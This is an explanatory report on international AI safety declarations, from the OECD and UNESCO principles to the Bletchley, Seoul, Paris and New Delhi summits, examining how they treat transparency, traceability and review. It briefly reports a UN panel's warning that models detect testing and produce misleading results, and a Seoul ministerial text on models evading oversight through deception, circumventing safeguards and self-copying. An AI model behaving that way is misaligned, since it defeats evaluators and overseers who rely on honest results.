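# International declarations on AI safety: what they say about transparency, traceability and review

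## What are AI safety declarations, and what do their main terms mean?

An AI safety declaration is a published statement in which governments, international organisations or companies set out shared principles or intentions for developing and using artificial intelligence safely. It creates no legal duty by itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental text of this kind in 2019, and dozens more have appeared since. Most contain the same few requests: AI systems should be transparent, people should be able to trace how a system was developed and what it did, somebody outside the company should be able to review it, and countries should work to common standards.

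In a recent example, nine governments and nine companies signed a text in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

### Declarations and other instruments

Declarations are soft law, meaning written norms that states or companies accept without taking on a legal obligation. A treaty creates legal obligations, but only for states that ratify it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies only one binding treaty on AI, the framework convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 countries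 and the European Union had signed it by March 2026 and that none had ratified it, so at that point the treaty did not yet bind anyone.

A statute applies directly to people and firms. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to companies on the European market without further action by member states, and individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. Most intergovernmental declarations address governments instead, so a company that disregards the OECD text breaches no legal obligation.

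Technical standards, written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set out in detail how to do something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but legislators can give it legal force by citing it in a law, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls incorporation by reference. A company pledge is a firm's promise about its own conduct. Schwab and colleagues left pledges out of their survey because companies have no mandate to govern. One advantage of pledges over declarations by states is that the signatory is the party that would have to do the work. The Paris Call is both a declaration and a pledge because governments and companies both signed it.

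Comparing these instruments requires looking at more than their legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law yet carry no penalty for ignoring it, while a statute can create a duty whose operation depends on rules not yet written.

### Why states choose soft law

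Speed is the most obvious reason to issue a declaration rather than pass a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and legislators have since revised the timetable for several of its duties. By contrast, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was cited within weeks. It appeals for oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Norway and Finland launched it on 21 September 2026 with leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, though a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. Seven weeks after the launch, the signatories of the Paris Call were already citing the September appeal as groundwork.

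Soft law also attracts a wider range of states. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, but Schwab and colleagues note that none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. By contrast, 193 states backed the non-binding recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan were among the first signatories of the Call for Control.

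Declarations are also easy to join. A head of government can sign one without a vote in parliament, and no court will hear a complaint about it. A government that loses interest doesn't need a withdrawal procedure. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit in 2025, and neither decision had legal consequences.

Supporters see soft law as a step toward binding rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as a transitional tool, useful for coordinating early action and building shared norms before a treaty is possible. Someone still has to take the next step, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that only states can turn such commitments into domestic law. Signatories can also neglect these commitments as easily as they made them. Golpayegani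 and colleagues believe the lack of any direct legal obligation has limited the practical effect of these texts.

The issuers fall into several groups: standing international bodies, summits, single governments, military alliances and companies.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (AI Principles) | OECD | 47 governments by 2025 |
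| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 | 19 countries and the EU |
| October 2021 | Principles of Responsible Use | NATO | 30 member states |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO | 193 states |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | United States | More than 50 states by 2024 |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | 1 government |
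| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | G7 | 7 countries and the EU |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | AI Safety Summit, United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies at the Seoul summit | 16 companies at launch |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN General Assembly | Assembly of 193 states |
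| February 2025 | Paris Statement | Paris AI Action Summit | 58 countries |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | AI Impact Summit, India | More than 80 states and organisations |
| September 2026 | Call for Control | Norway and Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Paris meeting, France | 9 governments and 9 companies |

The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable because they count different acts. UNESCO's 193 states adopted their text through the organisation's General Conference. Governments adhere to the OECD principles individually, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts 38 members and nine partner economies. At a summit, each delegation decides whether to sign a finished document. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China and India, supported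 the Paris Statement. The United States did not, which matters more for frontier models than the total because companies there build many of them.

### Four terms and one refused loan

Transparency means making information about an AI system, its maker or its use available to those who need it. Explainability means being able to give people an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Traceability means keeping records that let someone later reconstruct how a system was made and what it did. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions led to the system's behaviour at a given time. A system or its maker's conduct is reviewable, or "auditable" in some texts, if an outside body can examine and judge it.

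Drafters do not separate the four terms. According to *FUTURE-AI* (2021), an expert group that advised the European Commission treated traceability and explainability as parts of transparency, along with openness about a system's limitations. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) instead places traceability under accountability, alongside auditability. Two governments that promise "transparent" AI may therefore be promising different things.

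A loan application shows why the distinctions matter. Suppose a bank's machine-learning model rejects an applicant. The bank may be transparent, in that it discloses on its website that an AI system makes the decision, who supplies the system and what kinds of data it uses. Yet the applicant may still be unable to find out why the model rejected her, the bank may have no record of which version ran that day, and regulators may have no access to the system.

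Explainability means that the bank can give her a clear reason for its decision, such as that her debts came to more than 40 per cent of her income and that below that figure she would have got the money. A bank that can do this may still never have told its customers that a machine decides, may let no outsider inspect the model, and may delete its data every night, so that a month later nobody can reconstruct what happened.

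With traceability alone, the bank logs the model version, the data entered, the resulting score and the employee who approved the settings, so its engineers can replay the refusal exactly. But the model is a large neural network, and the replay consists of millions of arithmetic operations that nobody can turn into a reason. Neither the applicant nor the regulator can see the logs.

Finally, a regulator might have the right to send the model thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and to compare the refusals. It could then judge the system unfair even without a reason for any single refusal or a log of the case that prompted the complaint, and even if the public knew nothing about the system. In practice, regulators investigated Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021, *Reviewable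 Automated Decision-Making*).

Cobbe and colleagues define reviewability more strictly. They require records of every stage, from the decision to commission a system to the investigation of its effects, so a reviewable system must also be traceable, though it need not be explainable. They base this on English administrative law, under which courts examine public officials' decisions even though officials have no general duty to give reasons. The courts mostly look at the process, checking whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than at whether the outcome was right. In the loan example, a reviewer could check which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, what the bank entered for this applicant and what its staff did with the result, all without understanding the model's inner workings.

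Opaque systems are AI systems whose inner workings or development nobody can adequately inspect or understand. Cobbe and colleagues list several causes of opacity. Companies keep details secret for commercial reasons, most people lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and a model's mathematics does not match the way humans reason. Sometimes the people running a system did not think to keep records. Disclosure helps with secrecy but does little about the mismatch with human reasoning, and too much disclosure can bury the relevant facts. These limits are a reason to be cautious about any declaration that relies on transparency alone.

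### Review of what?

Even a careful definition of reviewability leaves open what the reviewer examines, which may be the system itself. In the Call for Control, leaders ask for independent evaluation, which means testing by qualified people who do not work for the developer and have enough access to assess the risks. The evidence in such a review is mainly test results.

A review may instead examine the developer's conduct. An outside body then checks who approved a release, whether staff could raise concerns, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. A model can pass or fail its tests whether or not its developer followed those rules. The Paris Call contains elements of both kinds of review, since its signatories promise third-party evaluation and also compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities.

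Review can also apply to the rules, which a legislature or an international body can revisit at set intervals. The OECD revised its 2019 principles in 2023 and 2024. The Paris Call asks for evaluation standards that keep pace with the models, but it sets no date for revising them.

A phrase like "reviewable regulatory mechanisms" could refer to arrangements for inspecting models, to a regulator's power over developers, or to regulations that are revised every few years. Diplomats with opposite aims could therefore agree to it, and a government could honour it by updating its guidelines every five years without ever giving evaluators access to a model.

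The word also doesn't specify what should happen after a review. Cobbe and colleagues follow an established account in which accountability requires someone who answers, someone entitled to judge the answer, and possible consequences. Those consequences are often missing. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that governments there had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings.

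### How to read the verbs

In treaties and statutes, "shall" marks a legal duty. Negotiators of non-binding texts usually write "should" instead, which expresses a recommendation. "Commit to" is about the strongest wording in a declaration. It means the signatory promises to do something, and others can later check whether it did. "Encourage" leaves the action to someone else, so a government that encourages companies to publish test results has kept its word even if none of them do. "Recognise" and "acknowledge" record agreement that something is true or important, but don't promise any action.

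The Paris Call's commitments range from firm to heavily qualified. Developers of frontier models "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". This wording is firm and specifies what they will disclose, but it includes no deadline or recipient. In the same sentence, developers also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the second qualifier, a company that has never allowed outside evaluation could argue that refusing it is consistent with its existing practices.

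The main verb of a sentence can also weaken a strong word such as "must". The developers "recognize the importance" that internal governance "must mandate" continuous risk management, so they have agreed that this is important but have not committed to doing it. On incident reporting, all the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which commits them neither to exploring the question nor to setting up a mechanism. Policy makers, by contrast, directly commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

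Who is supposed to act also matters. The Call for Control's phrase "mandatory pre-deployment testing" is stronger than most language in the field, but the leaders who signed it are calling on companies to adopt such testing and have not promised to require it.

A provision's wording is not a reliable guide to its legal force. Schwab and colleagues coded 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, and found 94 requirements phrased with "must", most of them outside binding law, and 55 recommendations that regulators could enforce in some way. When a financial supervisor tells the firms it licenses what they "should" do, the firms know it can raise the matter at its next inspection. Heads of government who sign a declaration have no comparable way to enforce it against one another.

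## What do the OECD, UNESCO and United Nations principles ask for?

The OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations have some of the widest memberships of the bodies that have issued principles on AI. All three ask for transparent AI, but they differ more on who should keep records of a system and whether anyone outside the company should be allowed to examine it.

### The OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. The first sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning any organisation or person with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. The second makes five recommendations to governments. The OECD expects governments that adhere to the Recommendation to do their best to carry it out.

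Under the transparency principle, AI actors should give people "meaningful information" so that they know in general what AI systems can and cannot do, and when they are dealing with one. Someone affected by a system's output should be able to understand it, and someone harmed by it should be able to challenge it. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without posing unreasonable risks. The accountability principle makes AI actors answerable for whether a system works properly and for respecting the other principles.

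Traceability now comes under accountability. AI actors "should ensure traceability, including in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made" over the system's life, to allow analysis of the system's outputs and responses to inquiries. For the bank in the loan example, the datasets would be the past loans from which the model learned, and the processes would include how engineers tested it. "Decisions" is less clear. It could mean choices people made, such as approving the model for use, or the model's own refusals. A bank could record only one of these and believe it had followed the clause.

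### What the 2024 revision changed

Until May 2024, the OECD text put its traceability clause under robustness, security and safety, and its accountability principle was a single sentence. Ministers then moved the traceability clause and rewrote several other clauses.

| Subject | Before May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Under robustness, security and safety; supports analysis of "outcomes" | Under accountability; supports analysis of "outputs" |
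| Explanation | People harmed can challenge an outcome using plain information on the factors and logic behind it | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
| Stopping a system | No specific provision | Mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm |
| Risk management | Each AI actor manages risks at every phase | The same, plus cooperation with suppliers, users and others |

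The clause begins "To this end", so moving it changed the purpose of the records. Before 2024 they served to keep a system robust and safe, but since then they have served to hold AI actors responsible for all the principles, including fairness, privacy and human rights. In its report on how governments had applied the principles, the OECD (2024) explained that traceability and risk management apply to every principle and every phase of a system's life.

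Suppose the bank's model is secure and never breaks down but refuses women more often than men with the same finances. The new placement gives the bank a clearer reason to keep the records that would reveal this. The move changes the emphasis more than it adds a duty, since the 2019 text already named bias among the risks to manage, and both versions call for the principles to be considered as a whole.

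The change from "outcomes" to "outputs" may narrow the clause slightly. The output of the bank's model is a score, while the outcome is that a family cannot buy a house. The OECD's summary of the revision does not mention this change, so the drafters may only have meant to tidy the wording.

The revised text adds the sources of data to the list of things an AI actor should explain, but it weakens the request with the phrase "where feasible and useful". This lets the operator of an opaque system reply that no explanation is feasible. The 2019 version had no such exception for this item, although the phrase "consistent with the state of art" already qualified the whole principle. People harmed by an output should still receive information that enables them to challenge it, but the text no longer specifies that this information must include the system's logic.

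The provision on overriding and retiring systems arose from a debate about whether humans might lose control of AI. The OECD report cites the discussions at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 as the reason for adding it.

Some gaps from 2019 remain. The text sets no period for keeping records and doesn't specify who may make an inquiry. It doesn't call for audits or outside evaluation. The only review it recommends to governments is of their own policies, regulations and assessment mechanisms.

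The OECD AI Principles say governments should promote global technical standards that a wide range of parties develop by consensus. The 2024 revision also asks governments to make their governance "interoperable". This means that different countries' rules fit together well enough, without having to be identical, for a company to reuse in one country much of the testing and paperwork it did for another.

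### The G20 version

In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its text, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka "welcomed" a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from it. Welcoming a text means approving of it without promising to apply it. This still extended the OECD's wording to G20 members that had no part in adopting it, including China, India and Russia. None of these three was among the 46 governments that had adhered to the OECD recommendation by December 2023.

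The OECD's later revision did not by itself amend the G20 text, which still lists traceability under robustness. A government that cites "the OECD and G20 principles" as a single text is therefore citing two slightly different documents.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, has 141 paragraphs and addresses governments much more directly than the OECD principles do. It also goes well beyond them on review, by recommending outside scrutiny and describing some ways to provide it.

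The recommendation's central paragraph on accountability calls for oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence, "including whistle-blowers' protection". It then asks that "both technical and institutional designs should ensure auditability and traceability" of AI systems. Institutional design matters because a company can refuse to show anyone a system's logs, however complete they are. Under the recommendation, the purpose of these records is to help states investigate harm and provide redress.

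Governments should set out an impact assessment procedure, particularly for public authorities, to predict the consequences of an AI system and reduce its risks. The assessment should cover algorithms, data and design processes, and should include external review. If a system might endanger human rights, its makers should test it broadly before putting it on the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. The assessments should be open to the public "where appropriate", which leaves that decision to the authority being assessed.

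A rejected loan applicant would do better under UNESCO's text than under the OECD's. UNESCO's text says she should be told that an algorithm informed the decision, be able to learn the reasons for it, and be able to put her case to a named member of staff who has the power to correct it. If a decision's effects are lasting and hard to reverse, a meaningful explanation should come with it. In cases of serious threats to human rights, transparency may require a company to share code or datasets. UNESCO also accepts that privacy, safety and security can justify disclosing less.

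The recommendation defines human oversight to include oversight by the public as well as by individual operators. It says states should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity at any stage of a system's life. It also says that, as a rule, people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

The document also asks for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that an assessor can determine objectively whether a system complies. Standards and certification are among its most practical ideas, but its wording on certification is among its weakest. States are only "encouraged" to consider certifying AI systems and recognising one another's certificates, with recertification if necessary, and the scheme should not burden small firms or hinder innovation.

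### How the readiness assessments work

UNESCO knew that many of its members lacked the laws and staff to do any of this, so it promised in the recommendation to develop a method for assessing how prepared a country is. It launched the method in Prague in December 2022, along with a tool for assessing the ethical impact of individual systems.

UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* describes how its staff, guided by an expert group, turned the broad dimensions in the recommendation into more concrete indicators. These dimensions include a country's laws, economy, education, infrastructure and culture. UNESCO and the country divide the assessment work. In Chile, the first country to publish a final report, UNESCO hired a local consulting firm that worked with the government and finished in under a year.

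About 50 countries had taken up the method by around 2024, 14 of them in Latin America, and more have joined since. India's technology ministry and UNESCO launched a report on India at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. Kazakhstan began its assessment that May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). These totals include both countries that have just started and those that have finished, so they measure interest better than results.

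The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that Cambodia had no finalised national AI strategy and that its institutional arrangements were somewhat fragmented. These findings help a ministry decide what to do first. But the assessment examines a country, not an AI system, so a government can complete one without anyone auditing a model.

### The General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

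The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote, both limited to non-military uses. The first, led by the United States and adopted in March, asks states to promote transparency and understandability in systems that make or support decisions about people, including by giving those people notice and an explanation. It also encourages internationally interoperable ways to identify and test for risks before release, and channels for users and third parties to report problems afterwards.

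China led the second resolution, in July, on capacity-building, which means helping developing countries with training, infrastructure and access to technology. It contains much less on disclosure or testing. The United States and China each accepted the other's text, which was easier because the two resolutions dealt with different problems and neither created an obligation.

The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024 as part of a wider UN agreement on the future of international cooperation. On AI, it commits states to promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight, and to supporting compatible governance approaches. It calls on standards bodies to work together on interoperable standards that uphold safety and human rights. It doesn't define transparency or specify what records developers should keep. Its more lasting contribution was to commit states to creating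 two new bodies, which the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025.

### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, including where scientists disagree. Its mandate requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027.

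In its preliminary report, the panel criticised the existing declarations and rules. It found dozens of instruments in use for building ethics and human rights into AI systems, but described them as fragmented and noted that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Most UN members therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local needs.

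This is a serious problem for the principles described so far, because a government can sincerely endorse auditability without employing anyone who could carry out an audit. The panel also warned that leading models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and at producing misleading results, so even a qualified evaluator with full access may reach the wrong conclusion.

The panel made no recommendations. Its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work on evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This may help the panel keep the confidence of governments that disagree with one another, but it leaves them to decide how to act on the findings. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that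 the report leaves unresolved how the panel understands, protects and demonstrates the independence on which its value depends.

### The Global Dialogue

The second body is an annual meeting, open to all UN members, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups exchange practices and look for common approaches. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations included the interoperability of governance approaches in one theme and transparency, accountability and human oversight in another.

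Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and oversight also scored highly.

The main written product of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. These were AI's promise for development when weighed against its risks, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights, especially those of children, and stronger cooperation toward interoperable approaches. The list does not include traceability or audit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue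 on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also identifies capacity, rights and cooperation as the recurring themes.

A co-chairs' summary records what the co-chairs heard and is not binding. At a Brookings forum later that month, some participants valued the meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's future is also less secure than the panel's. The panel has a three-year term, but Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

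### Are the principles too general to apply?

In December 2023, the OECD surveyed the governments that had adopted its AI principles. Most reported positive results, but some had trouble using the principles, mainly in turning high-level values into practical measures. They asked for detailed guidelines, technical standards, certification and better monitoring. Several thought the principles were not enough to deal with AI's risks without additional measures such as regulation, and one stressed that more work might be needed on frontier systems. One of the survey's questions received only seventeen answers, so these views may not represent all the adherents.

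The objection is fair for traceability. One bank might record only which model version it used each month, while another stores every input and every human approval for ten years. Both could describe their practice as "appropriate to the context", and a regulator could not tell from the clause which bank has fallen short.

The OECD wanted its principles to be flexible enough to last, and in 2024 it extended them to generative AI without starting again, although they were written before ChatGPT. Their generality also let governments with very different legal systems agree to them. A text that specified log formats and retention periods would have attracted fewer governments and become outdated sooner. Whether the OECD has supplied the missing detail elsewhere is a separate question.

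The OECD has published a framework for classifying AI systems and a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. It also hosts the system through which companies report on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. This guidance gives organisations a starting point, but it doesn't settle what the traceability clause requires in a particular case.

The OECD also treats the large number of initiatives in its policy database as proof of the adherents' commitment. Twice a year it invites national contact points to report what their governments are doing. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy. The database now draws on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

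The numbers are not enough to show that, because governments report their own initiatives and entries in the database don't have to be policies. One entry, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), only describes the UN panel. The OECD's examples of transparency in practice include a French law on government algorithms from 2016, three years before the principles existed. For traceability, it lists a planned national data dictionary in Türkiye and a US memorandum on access to traceable federal data. Both concern the government's own data and would not help anyone reconstruct what a company's AI system did. Canada's rules for federal agencies are a better example, because they require an agency to complete and publish an impact assessment before it launches an automated decision system.

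The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Its online monitor has collected cases from news reports since 2023, so it misses those that journalists don't cover. In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, such as the system involved, the people harmed and the severity of the harm. If countries use the same criteria, they can compare cases and notice when the same fault appears in several places.

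The form is more specific than the principles about what an official should record, but using it is voluntary, and its usefulness depends on the records available. A regulator who fills it in after a wrongful loan refusal still has to find out which version of the model ran that day, and may have to rely on the bank's own logs.

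## What did governments agree at the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi?

While the OECD and the United Nations worked on principles for AI in general, the British government started a separate series of summits on the risks of the most capable models. The first took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second with Britain, France the third with India, and India the fourth, in February 2026. The number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 28 at the first summit to 90 at the fourth. The wording on severe risk became more specific at the second summit, in Seoul, and had disappeared by the third, in Paris.

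### Bletchley, November 2023

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories warned that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People might misuse a model on purpose, or developers might fail to keep it acting as they intended. The signatories were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also acknowledged that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict.

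The signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes running safety tests and evaluations. They also encouraged developers and others to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. This covers plans but not necessarily results, so a company could announce that it tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, keep every result private, and still have done what the governments encouraged.

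The governments also planned to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and each would develop its own policies to deal with them. Those policies were to include "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities", evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. Metrics matter because companies' own figures are hard to compare. If one developer reports that its model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and another reports 90 per cent, a regulator can't tell which model is safer unless both used similar requests. The declaration set no date for producing the metrics and accepted that national approaches might differ.

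The next day, a smaller group went further on testing. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome. The governments recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to share the results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where the company would offer the model, and to develop shared testing standards "in due course". China, India and Brazil had signed the main declaration but were not part of this group. Britain issued the text as a chair's statement, without signatures, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than the declaration.

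### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced three government texts, which Australia's Department of Industry reprinted together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed to the first two on 21 May.

The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' main text, is quite general. In it, they described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and called for interoperable governance frameworks. They supported the creation of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test and study AI, and noted the safety commitments companies made at the same summit. They referred to a "broad range of risks" but not to catastrophic or severe ones.

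The leaders annexed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. They wanted reproducible evidence, meaning that a second laboratory can repeat a test and get the same result. They listed possible steps toward this, writing that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. If the British and Japanese institutes use compatible methods, for example, one can rely on the other's findings instead of testing the same model from scratch.

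Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative agreed the third text, a ministerial statement, on 22 May. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not on this list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The statement's language on severe risk is the most specific of any summit text. Ministers recognised that a model could pose such a risk if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. They recognised that a model could also pose a severe risk if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without human approval.

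The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. For biological weapons, a model might cross the threshold if it let a person with basic training complete work that normally requires an expert. The developer would then know that the model needs stronger safeguards. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

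Their wording on testing was softer than that of the chair's statement at Bletchley. They recognised that they had an increasing role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks, which a government can do without ensuring that any evaluation takes place. On transparency, they encouraged companies and others to be open throughout a system's life. They also named explainability and interpretability, the ability to understand how a model works internally, among the principles of AI safety.

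### Paris, February 2025

France gave its summit a wider subject and invited many more participants. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. This made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment, and the government announced commitments of more than €109 billion. By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final text, including China. EU governments had received the text three days before the summit opened, in a Council of the EU document titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

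Little of the Paris Statement concerns safety or transparency; much more of it is about digital divides, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to continue work on AI transparency, but did not specify who should disclose what. The statement contains nothing on external evaluation or catastrophic harm, and it doesn't include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to prepare.

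The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) explained that the British government agreed with much of the text but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street had also argued on the day that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security".

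Some observers doubted this explanation. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. In an interview covered by LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, a British minister denied that the government was siding with the new US administration. His denial doesn't settle the matter, but the statement is vague on national security, which fits the government's official complaint.

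The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no official reason. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, available in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry as it was taking off, and he wanted international rules that help people create AI technology. He did not discuss the statement itself. PYMNTS reported that a source close to the organisers had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. The two governments therefore seem to have had almost opposite objections, with Britain wanting more substance on security and the United States wary of international regulation in general.

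French President Emmanuel Macron answered in his closing address, after Vance had left. DW reported that Macron also favoured cutting red tape but thought people would not trust AI without some regulation.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India released the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, two days after the date on the text. News reports gave different totals for its supporters because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on the first day. Three days later the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the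 International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The extra name appears to be Colombia, which is missing both from IANS's three late additions and from an earlier copy with 89 endorsers, the Indian embassy in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

The declaration has seven pillars, and India attached at least one voluntary initiative to each.

| Pillar | Voluntary initiative |
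|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
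| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on resilient infrastructure |

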